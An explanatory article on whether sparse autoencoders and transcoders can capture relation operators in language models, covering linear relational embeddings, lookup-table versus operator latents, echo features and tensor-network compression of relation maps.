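# Can sparse dictionary features capture relation operators in language models?

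## What is a dictionary feature, and what is a relation operator?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking it into parts a person can understand. Many of them use sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions learned from data. A handful of these directions are enough to rebuild the numbers inside the network at a given moment. In language models (the networks behind chatbots), researchers have found directions for Polish surnames and for refusing a request, among many others.

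Relations are a harder case for dictionary features. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can usually do the same for Japan and Italy, so it is natural to suppose that it uses a single operation, "capital of", to get from each country to its capital. Such an operation turns one vector into another, and it is not obvious that a list of directions can describe it.

### Activations and the residual stream

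A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which start with one vector of numbers per token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions, so in "The capital of France is", the position of "is" can receive information from the position of "France". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons. Each sublayer adds its output to its input vector, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues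 (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

Activations mostly can't be understood neuron by neuron. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps do limited harm because few of the properties are present on any one input.

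### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. Given an activation x, it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction, and the encoder measures how strongly x points along it; the function σ then sets weak or negative results to zero. What remains is the sparse code f(x), a list of perhaps sixteen thousand or a million numbers, nearly all zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each nonzero number by the matching column of W_dec and adds everything up. Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

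‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on f(x))

The SAE must therefore reconstruct its input vector using few active entries. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the entries (the L1 norm), which makes the active entries too small as well as few. Many newer SAEs directly penalise L0, the number of entries active on one input. The method is still used in much this form. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 entries on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with targets of 80 and 160 active entries per token.

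Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because they worried that the stronger methods mathematicians have for recovering sparse codes would find structure that the network itself cannot use. Their encoder is built like an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as powerful as the network's own MLP layers.

A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary, with an encoder direction that detects and a decoder direction that writes. A feature is a property that the model itself represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, but Lieberum and colleagues separated the terms because researchers have to establish that a latent matches a feature rather than assume it. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million ever fired, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). The survey also cites an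 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that any particular latent corresponds to a feature.

### The transcoder

An SAE describes a vector at one place. To describe what an MLP does, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same encoder, the same sparse code and the same form of decoder, but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

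‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. It receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output. The encoder direction of a transcoder latent therefore belongs to the space of inputs and its decoder direction to the space of outputs, so each latent is a small rule: when this pattern comes in, add that vector. With an SAE, a researcher who wants to know how one latent influences a later one must work through thousands of neurons whose behaviour changes with the input. With transcoders, part of the answer comes straight from the weights.

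Researchers disagree about whether this reduces accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 latents of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. Their transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. But Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders did worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that they compared. The results may differ because each team tuned one method better than the other.

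The skip transcoder is a variant that bears directly on relations. It adds a term W_skip x, a matrix applied to the whole input alongside the latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) included this term so that the latents could focus on the nonlinear part of the MLP's computation while the matrix handled rotations and other linear maps. If a relation is a linear map inside an MLP, some of it could end up in that matrix, where nobody has split it into parts or labeled it.

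### Relations as maps

A standard way to write a fact is as a triple (subject, relation, object), such as (France, capital of, Paris). In a network, the subject and object are vectors, s and o. A relation operator is a function R such that R(s) is close to o whenever the triple is true. The same function must work for every country, whereas a table of country–city pairs would work only for the countries it lists.

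The linear version of this idea goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*. They represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, and applied a relation to a concept by multiplying the vector by the matrix. Their first example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", with the count starting again at 0 after 9. If the digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252 degrees). They had a program learn vectors and matrices from 70 of the 90 possible triples, such as (4, +3, 7). It found an equivalent arrangement and completed all 90 correctly.

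Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices by giving each concept v_i a probability proportional to exp(−‖R·a − v_i‖²) and maximising the probability of the right answer b. This pushes the wrong answers away from the product R·a. Minimising only the distance between R·a and b would allow a trivial solution, in which every vector and matrix shrinks to zero.

The second task used 112 triples describing two families, with 24 people and twelve relations such as "aunt" and "father". With vectors of only three dimensions, the method answered correctly on twelve triples held out of training. In one case, the training data excluded every triple that identified the aunts of a boy named Colin, and the method still found both. Earlier neural networks had typically made one or two errors with just four triples held out.

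The drawback is that every relation needs its own matrix, whose size grows with the square of the vectors' dimension. Paccanaro and Hinton suggested building the matrices for many relations as mixtures of a smaller set of learned basis matrices. This proposal, which they did not try in that work, amounts to a dictionary whose elements are maps.

### Reading a map out of a transformer

Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors to suit their matrices. A language model's vectors are instead trained to help predict the next token, so whether any linear map takes the model's vector for France to its vector for Paris has to be tested. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) looked for such maps. They call each one a linear relational embedding (LRE), after the earlier method, and write it as W_r s + b_r, where W_r is a matrix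 for the relation r, s is the subject's vector, and b_r is a constant vector.

They take s from the last token of the subject at some intermediate layer, and o from the last layer, where the model turns the vector into a prediction. Everything that happens between the two, across all the remaining layers, is a function o = F(s, c), where c is the surrounding text that brings up the relation. This function is far from linear. Near any one input s₀, however, calculus supplies a linear approximation:

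F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

Here W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. This much is true of any smooth function, so it is not evidence about relations. The substantive hypothesis is that the same W and b work for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian and the constant at eight examples of a relation and average them to get W_r and b_r. Each prompt begins with the other seven examples already completed, so that the model produces a capital and not some other plausible next word. The averaging works to the extent that departures from linearity cancel out across subjects. Because they fit no classifier, the common worry that a probe has learned the relation by itself does not apply.

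The raw estimate turned out to be too shallow. Transformers contain normalisation steps that rescale vectors to a standard size, so a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right and its magnitude wrong. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the real change in output between two countries with the change their matrix predicted, the real one was about 4.2 times larger for "capital of". They multiply the matrix by a constant β to compensate:

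LRE(s) = βW_r s + b_r

β is a fudge factor, though a modest one, with a single value per model. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, it was set to 2.25, where the two test scores agreed best across relations. Average faithfulness, the first of those scores, is 0.43 with β at 1 and 0.59 with β at 2.25. With β at zero, only the constant vector is left, so every country gets the same answer and the average falls to 0.17.

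### The two tests, and what they found

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same object. For Italy, for example, the LRE is applied to the subject's activation, and the result is passed to the model's output stage. The LRE is counted as correct if the top token matches the full model's prediction. Only the first token of the object is compared, which is harmless for most relations but misleading for a few, such as those involving universities, because many of their names begin with "University of".

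A map could pass this test and still have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. The causality test addresses that by running the map backwards. To turn the answer "Paris" into "Rome", take the difference between the two output vectors, o′ − o, and use the inverse of W_r to find the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues then add Δs to the activation for France, let the model finish running, and count the edit as a success if "Rome" is the model's top prediction. In practice a full inverse amplifies noise, so they keep only the strongest directions of the matrix. For "capital of", they keep 68 directions, out of the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's activations.

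They tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, grammar and social bias, mainly on GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, they found LREs that reproduced the model's answer for a majority of subjects. The scores vary widely, as a selection from GPT-J shows.

| Relation | Distinct objects in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
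| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Typical gender of an occupation | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sport a professional plays | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Evolution of a Pokémon | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The score for capitals is better evidence than the score for occupations, because random guessing would get about half of the occupations right but almost none of the 24 capitals. The capitals score is based on few cases, since only 24 countries are in the data, and eight are used for the estimate and sixteen for the test. But it changes little with the wording of the prompt (0.84 to 0.87 over four phrasings). Across relations, the maps also give similar results on subjects that appear alone, with no text to indicate which relation is wanted. This suggests that the activation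 for France contains some information about Paris even when the prompt doesn't mention capitals.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, to make it output the false answer. The model's top answer was correct on 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while LREs applied to the subject's activation ranked the correct object first on 54%.

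No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% on "company CEO", although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted. They suspect that a linear encoding at a single layer can't handle relations with a very large set of possible answers. This explanation fits the father and CEO relations, but it fits less well with Pokémon, where the map fails with only 44 possible answers, or with the superlatives of adjectives, where it scores 0.93 with 79. Whatever the reason, GPT-J evidently retrieves some facts in a way that no single matrix approximates.

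The simpler alternatives did worse even where LREs work. One is the identity, which passes s to the output stage unchanged, treating the activation for France as if it were already the prediction "Paris". Another is a translation, s + b, which adds the same vector to every country's activation. It follows the old idea from word embeddings that the step from France to Paris is the same as the step from Japan to Tokyo. Linear regression on the same eight examples also did worse than the averaged Jacobian.

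The translation's weakness creates a problem for dictionaries. If "capital of" were one fixed vector to add, an ordinary latent could represent it with its decoder direction. But the full map also needs the matrix W_r. On GPT-J, a latent consists of two directions and a bias, or about eight thousand numbers, while W_r has almost seventeen million, and even a version cut down to 68 directions has over half a million. Later experiments have also tested how much of such a matrix is specific to its relation. An SAE lists what is present in a vector, so it is unclear whether even a very large one can represent an LRE, which describes how one vector becomes another.

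## What can a sum of feature directions express about a map?

A latent that fires on "The capital of France is" could represent the relation, the answer, or the map. A latent for the relation would fire on "The capital of" followed by any country and signal to later layers that the answer should be a capital. A latent for the answer, Paris, would fire just as readily on text about the Eiffel Tower. A latent for the map would represent the operation that yields Paris from France and Tokyo from Japan. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires. Doing so distinguishes a latent for the answer from the other two, but not those two from each other, because both would fire whenever capitals come up.

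Forcing the latent on does not distinguish these two either. If a researcher forces it on in a prompt about France's currency and the model answers "Paris", the latent may have computed Paris, or it may have added a signal that a later layer used to compute Paris. A signal can be the same vector for every country, while a map usually has to produce different vectors for France and Japan. A latent can vary only how much of its one decoder direction it adds, so a single latent can be a map only if the map is very simple.

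### When one direction is enough

The simplest case is a translation, o = s + b, which one latent can implement exactly. For example, its encoder detects that the text concerns capitals, its decoder direction is b, and the addition happens in the residual stream. The same latent then both indicates the relation and implements the map.

Word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, made this idea famous. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example Paris − France + Italy = Rome, and reports that averaging the difference over ten pairs instead of one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports something similar inside GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. When the model names Poland's capital, the vector at the last position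 first decodes to "Poland". The MLP in layer 19 then adds its output, and the vector decodes to "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with that one output vector on nonsense prompts, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. "Beijing" became the top prediction, though nothing in the text concerned capitals. Across all the countries tested, the right capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. They found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, and its effect on capitals was weaker in the larger GPT-J.

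So a fixed direction can perform part of the mapping, probably the last part, because the vector in this experiment already decodes to the country's name. When Hernandez and colleagues started from the subject's activation at an intermediate layer, a translation did much worse than a full LRE.

### Why a matrix does not reduce to a direction

Now take o = Ws + b. The vector that has to be added to s is

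o − s = (W − I)s + b

where I is the identity matrix. For two countries s₁ and s₂, these additions differ by (W − I)(s₁ − s₂). They are equal only if W leaves the difference between the two countries unchanged. In other words, one vector serves all countries only when the capitals are arranged among themselves exactly as the countries are.

Adding a fixed vector can fail badly to express a map, as with Paccanaro and Hinton's digits on a circle, where "+3" is a rotation. Because 0 and 5 are on opposite sides of the circle, the step from 0 to 3 and the step from 5 to 8 point in opposite directions. The ten steps average to zero, so the best single vector for "+3" is the zero vector.

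Everything a single latent adds lies along one line, even if the latent fires more strongly for some digits than for others. If the required additions span 20 dimensions, producing them takes at least 20 decoder directions.

Relations vary considerably in how much they depend on the matrix and how much on the translation. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the parts of the LRE separately on GPT-J, using word pairs from a standard analogy test. For 14 relations of word form, such as singular to plural, the matrix alone (W_r s, without the constant) matched the model's answer 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full LRE. For the other relations, which covered word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the matrix alone matched 40% of the time and the full LRE 61%. Purely additive versions could not reproduce the word-form relations.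 But for an object's usual colour, tested on Llama-7b, the matrix alone scored 19%, adding the constant to s scored 45%, and the full LRE scored 70%. Xia and Kalita did not test whether their maps were causal. Still, a dictionary that can represent only translations should do tolerably on colours and fail on plurals.

### What several latents can do together

A transcoder has more room than a single latent, since many of its latents can be active at once. Write e_i for the encoder direction of latent i, d_i for its decoder direction, b_i for its bias and c for a constant vector. The transcoder computes

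TC(x) = Σ_i d_i ReLU(e_i·x + b_i) + c

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A small enough change in x leaves the set A of active latents as it was. Within that range ReLU does nothing to the active latents and removes the rest:

TC(x) = Σ_{i∈A} d_i (e_i·x + b_i) + c

The Jacobian is therefore

J = Σ_{i∈A} d_i e_iᵀ

Each product d_i e_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix that reads along e_i and writes along d_i, so a sum of k such products has rank at most k. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian therefore cannot exceed its L0. Olah (2025) notes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the Jacobian of any ReLU layer is also a sum of such products, with neurons in place of latents. But an ordinary MLP layer can have thousands of active neurons, so its Jacobian can have a much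 higher rank.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses the same algebra to rewrite a transcoder as a decomposition of the layer's weights into rank-one pieces. Each latent has one piece, which contributes only when that latent fires. On this reading, a transcoder is already a dictionary of maps, but each map has rank one, so a relation operator of higher rank has to be a group of them.

This limit matters for operators of realistic size. Hernandez and colleagues' edits for "capital of" used 68 directions, and the Qwen dictionaries described earlier allow only 80 or 160 active latents per token. An operator of that size would take up a large share of those latents, although the comparison is rough because an LRE summarises many layers and each layer's transcoder has its own set of active latents.

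A skip transcoder adds W_skip to the Jacobian and so avoids the rank limit. But W_skip is the same matrix on every input, whether the text concerns capitals or currencies, so anything specific to one relation must still come from the latents. An ordinary SAE has no map of this sort, because it is trained to reconstruct its own input, and a perfect SAE would compute the identity.

### A table and an operator for 200 countries

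A group of latents can thus represent an operator, but a small example suggests that training often would not find that group.

Suppose there are 200 countries, each with an activation vector s of length 1, and these vectors span only 20 dimensions. When the text concerns capitals, the MLP's input is x = s + r, where r is a vector of length 1 orthogonal to all the country vectors. Otherwise the input is s. The MLP outputs Ws when r is present and zero when it is absent, where W is a matrix of rank 20.

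One transcoder that reproduces this is a lookup table, with one latent per country. Let m be the largest dot product between any two countries. The latent for France computes

ReLU(s_France·x + r·x − (1 + m))

When France and the request are both present, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 − m = 1 − m. With any other country, or without the request, it gives zero. The decoder direction is W s_France, rescaled to make the output exact. The table uses 200 latents per relation, only one of which is active at a time.

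The other transcoder implements the operator. Split W into 20 rank-one parts, W = Σ u_k v_kᵀ, and let a = v_k·x be what part k reads from the input. The transcoder has to pass a on when r is present and block it otherwise. A latent cannot output negative numbers, so each part needs a pair:

ReLU(a + M(r·x − 1)) − ReLU(−a + M(r·x − 1))

Here M is any number larger than a ever gets. When r·x = 1, the terms with M vanish and the pair gives ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), which is a. When r·x = 0, both latents receive a negative input and output zero. The decoder directions are u_k and −u_k. Twenty pairs make 40 latents, and for a typical country one latent of each pair is active.

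| | Lookup table | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per relation | 200 | 40 |
| Active latents when the text concerns capitals | 1 | about 20 |
| Rank of the Jacobian | 1 | 20 |
| Error on the 200 countries | none | none |
| Output for a new country | nothing, or part of another country's capital | the right capital |

The operator needs one-fifth as many latents as the table, but the training loss doesn't penalize dictionary size. It penalizes error, which is zero in both cases, and active latents, of which the operator has about 20 times as many. An L1 penalty, which sums activations instead of counting active latents, reduces this difference. If the decoder directions have length 1 and the operator's 20 parts contribute equally at right angles, its activations sum to √20, or about 4.5, times the table's. Training should therefore produce the table as long as the dictionary has 200 latents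 available for it.

The operator and the table give different results for a new country. Suppose the model knows the capital of Bhutan, but the transcoder's training data never included a prompt about it. Bhutan's activation lies in the same 20 dimensions as those of the other countries, so the operator handles it correctly. The table has no latent for Bhutan. Either no latent fires, or the latent for a country with a very similar activation fires, perhaps Nepal's, and the transcoder writes some amount of the Kathmandu direction.

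Olah trained transcoders on a toy problem with much the same structure. The target layer computes the absolute value of each input number with a pair of ReLUs, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On random sparse inputs, the transcoder found these pairs. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent that activated on this input and produced the whole answer, using one active latent instead of three, although the original layer has no special mechanism for this input. How strongly this memorising latent appeared depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the weight of the sparsity penalty.

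A country that appears very often next to the word "capital" is a repeated input in this sense. Olah also tried adding a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, which largely removed the memorising latent. It would also penalise the table in the country example, where a Jacobian of rank 1 replaces one of rank 20. He presents all this as preliminary, and doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly in a real model, because superposition adds many small, meaningless components to it. Researchers had already found table-like latents in a real model, for sums such as 6 + 9.

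### Relations between features that are both present

The relations discussed so far are computations from one vector to another. A network may also have to represent a relation within a single vector, for example that France is the subject of a sentence and Japan the object. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways this could work and consider what features a dictionary would learn in each case. They acknowledge that their arguments are conjectural, and the arguments mostly concern idealised cases.

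A plain sum keeps no order. Add a vector for a duck to a vector for a capybara, and the result is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. One repair is to pass each vector through its own matrix before adding:

z = Ax + By

If A and B are random rotations, (x, y) and (y, x) now give different results, and we can check whether the feature v is in the first position by taking the dot product of z with Av. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention does something similar when it copies information from one token to another, although real attention matrices have low rank and may not be close to orthogonal.

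An SAE trained on vectors of the form x + Ay, where x and y are sparse sums of the same m features, should find 2m directions, v₁ to v_m and Av₁ to Av_m. France, for example, would appear twice, once as itself and once as "France in the other position". Wattenberg and Viégas call the copies echo features and the general problem feature multiplicity. The matrix A, which is the relational part, is not in the dictionary. It exists only as a regularity across pairs of entries, and the SAE does not record which entries are paired. The regularity is recoverable in principle. If a single matrix mapped many latents onto their apparent duplicates, that would be good evidence for this kind of binding, and it would also help organize the dictionary by matching each feature with its copy.

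Echo features could also mislead anyone who uses latents to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token a transformed copy of the token before it. Toxicity then has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A classifier trained on the last token of a prompt might pick up only Av and still predict toxic text well. But if later layers rely mainly on v, subtracting Av would do little to prevent toxic text. The best direction for predicting behaviour would then differ from the best one for changing it, as several experiments have found.

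Their other main case is the tensor product, xyᵀ, a table of every entry of x times every entry of y. It is bilinear, and it keeps order. It is also far too big, with n² numbers where the activation has n, so a network would have to squeeze it back down with some projection π. If x and y are sums over m features with weights a_i and b_j, the result is

π(xyᵀ) = Σ_{i,j} a_i b_j π(v_i v_jᵀ)

An SAE's input would contain m² possible directions, one for each combination. For m = 16,000 that is 256 million. Many combinations would be too rare in the training data for any latent to learn them. For example, "inspiring architecture" may be too rare even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for what a network represents but dictionary learning misses in this way. They see a possible sign of products in the dictionaries of Bricken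 and colleagues, which had separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. However, the evidence that real networks use tensor products is mixed, and latents can split by context for other reasons.

In both cases a dictionary could reconstruct the activations well and still leave out the relational structure. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *Projecting Assumptions*, showing that each type of SAE assumes a certain geometry. An SAE with a ReLU encoder, for instance, assumes that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest, and one that always keeps the same number of active latents assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions. In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions. A dictionary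 made of directions is designed to capture features that are directions, so the absence of an operator from it is poor evidence that the network has none.

### Can a large enough dictionary tabulate everything?

One objection is that tables look bad only because the dictionaries are small. A transcoder with enough latents could indeed store every answer for a finite set of prompts, including Bhutan. That might be enough to predict the model's output on those prompts.

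The number of latents grows quickly, though. A hundred relations over ten thousand entities could require a million latents, compared with 13,600 for a hundred operators of rank 68 if the latents are built in pairs as above. Lindsey and colleagues, who work with some of the largest transcoders, expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take "an astronomical number of features" and many more parameters than the model has.

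Additional latents might not go to the missing entries either. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. A large SAE might therefore use new latents to divide a common feature more finely instead of to represent a rare one. In one simulation, where the loss on a single frequent feature kept falling in this way, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. It is not known whether this happens in language models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the SAEs stopped subdividing early.

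A complete table could also be wrong about the mechanism. It gives the right capital for each stored country but the wrong response when someone changes the country's activation a little, and researchers rely on such changes to find out how a model works. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match those of the real MLP less well as the transcoders grew. This would be expected if larger dictionaries memorise more, though the paper does not establish that as the cause.

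The objection holds where the model itself uses a table. As Olah says, models very likely memorise some inputs, and a latent that reproduces this memorisation describes the model accurately. GPT-J's knowledge of people's fathers, for which no good LRE was found, may be memorised in this way. So before dismissing a table-like latent, one has to find out whether the model has an operator that the latent has replaced.

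### Four tests for an operator

Latents that have captured a relation operator should work on entities that were not used to find them, be the same across prompts, have a causal effect, and compose with other operators.

The easiest test to run is the held-out test, which involves choosing latents using eight countries and checking whether they also produce the capitals of others. Latents that are only table entries would not fire for a ninth country. Failure is hard to interpret, though, because SAEs can fail on new combinations even when the underlying structure is a sum of directions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data in which some features never occurred together, and the SAEs did badly when tested on the missing combinations. Given the true directions, a standard sparse-coding algorithm recovered the features almost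 perfectly, but it did not close the gap when it used the SAE's own directions, which were substantially wrong. A dictionary may therefore fail on France with "capital of" because of how it was trained, regardless of what the model does.

A map can generalise to new subjects without being specific to its relation. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), LREs are faithful for exactly those relations where the subject's activation readily brings up the answer even under a neutral prompt. A map for "capital of" can then work on new countries because each country's activation already points towards its capital.

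Reuse means that the model also uses the latents active for "The capital of France is" to answer "What is the capital of France?" The evidence for LREs falls slightly short of showing this. Hernandez and colleagues got causality scores between 0.92 and 0.94 for capitals with four phrasings, but they estimated a new map for each phrasing. The similar scores show that every phrasing has a good map, but not whether it is the same map.

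A test of causality has to change the country while leaving the request alone, and check that the answer changes as the map predicts. Switching the latents off and seeing the capital disappear is not enough, since removing a latent that indicates the relation would do that too. Hernandez and colleagues run this kind of test with their inverse edits. An edit could succeed merely by writing "Rome" into France's position, so as a control they tried inserting the answer's own vector there. Their edits behaved differently from the control and much more like replacing France's activation with Italy's. Causality began to fall once they kept more than 256 directions of the matrix, while faithfulness stayed level. An operator can therefore contain many useless directions without its predictions getting worse.

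Composition is the most demanding test, and LREs in their usual form cannot be composed. Getting from Mount Fuji to Tokyo, for example, would require applying "located in the country" and then "capital of". But an LRE maps an activation from the middle of the network to one from the last layer, so its output is the wrong kind of vector to use as the next LRE's input. Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices can be composed because their inputs and outputs share one space. Multiplying the rotations for "+1" and "+2" gives the rotation for "+3".

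A dictionary can also hide composition that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders whose latents can write to several later layers at once. In a toy model with known logic, these transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. Such a dictionary would go straight from Mount Fuji to Tokyo, skipping the intermediate step, Japan. A researcher could expose the shortcut by replacing Japan with Italy at that step in the model. A model that composes the two relations will then answer "Rome", while the dictionary's account still leads to Tokyo.

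## Do relation operators belong to single relations, or do they read out attributes already present?

The model may not contain an operator for "capital of" that a dictionary could find or miss, although the four tests assume it does. An LRE starts from the activation for France at an intermediate layer, and that activation may already contain Paris, the euro and the French language. The model would then only have to select the one that answers the prompt. An SAE is well suited to listing such attributes, so if relations work by selection, much of the difficulty described so far might disappear.

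### Enrichment and extraction

The idea draws heavily on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut this probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject afterwards.

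The subject's activation comes to encode related facts, which Geva and colleagues call enrichment. They passed this activation through the model's output stage and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. In the later layers, close to half of these were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The model extracts the answer later, mostly through attention. In 68% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention sublayer's update to the last position had the answer as its top-ranked token.

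But extraction is more than copying. In the subject's activation, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so it was a good candidate but far from the top. In 30% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer) linked the subject's token directly to the answer. Such a head could produce Paris from France even if the earlier layers had not put Paris into the activation.

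### Forty-seven operators in one small network

If operators only pick out attributes, operators for different relations might have a lot in common. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, looked for common structure by trying to compress the operators for all 47 of Hernandez and colleagues' relations at once. Stacked, the 47 matrices for GPT-J form an order-3 tensor (an array of numbers with three indices) with about 788 million entries.

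Christ and colleagues replaced the stack with a tensor network, which consists here of a small core tensor and three matrices that connect it to the model's vectors. Given a vector v_r for the relation, the network produces an operator:

a = P_rᵀ v_r

W_r = P_o (Σ_k a_k C_k) P_sᵀ

The matrix P_r shrinks the relation's vector to a short list of numbers, a. Each number a_k sets how much to use of C_k, a slice of the core tensor. This mixture of slices is close to Paccanaro and Hinton's suggestion that each relation's matrix could be a mixture of shared basis matrices. When the operator acts on a country, P_sᵀ shrinks the country's activation, the mixture transforms it, and P_o expands the result to full size. Summing over shared indices in this way is called contraction. An extra entry fixed at 1 in the subject's vector supplies the constant b_r. The result is bilinear in the relation and the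 subject. If the core measures 50 by 30 by 50, the whole network has about 607,000 parameters.

Christ and colleagues left GPT-J fixed and trained the network to give the right answers. Networks with under a million parameters scored higher than LREs made by the averaged-Jacobian method, which averaged 0.41. These scores count matches with the true object, not with the model's prediction. The networks also beat low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation, so sharing across relations helps. The comparison with the Jacobian method favors the network, because each LRE uses only eight examples. For subjects outside the training data, the networks averaged 0.42 on an extended set of 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

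### Swapping operators between relations

To find out what the operators share, Christ and colleagues applied each one to the subjects of every other relation, a procedure they call cross-evaluation. For instance, they also scored the operator estimated from landmarks and their countries on languages and the countries where people speak them. If operators were specific to their relations, each would score high only on its own relation.

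The table for the 79 relations instead has blocks of high scores. One block contains relations whose answer is a country, another contains antonyms of adjectives and nouns, and a third contains the typical gender of occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics. Scores between unrelated blocks are around zero. The same blocks appear in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that LREs mostly extract coarse properties of a subject, such as its country or gender, and do not encode individual relations.

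The evidence is better for some blocks than for others. The gender operators score about 0.65 on each other's subjects, which is not impressive with only two possible answers. Some of the overlap is superficial. The operator for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "brightest" often begins with the same token as "bright". Relations that Christ and colleagues had expected to share an "age" property had nothing in common. In the original 47 relations, most operators worked best on their own relation, with little overlap, yet the set still compressed well, so shared properties can't fully explain the compression.

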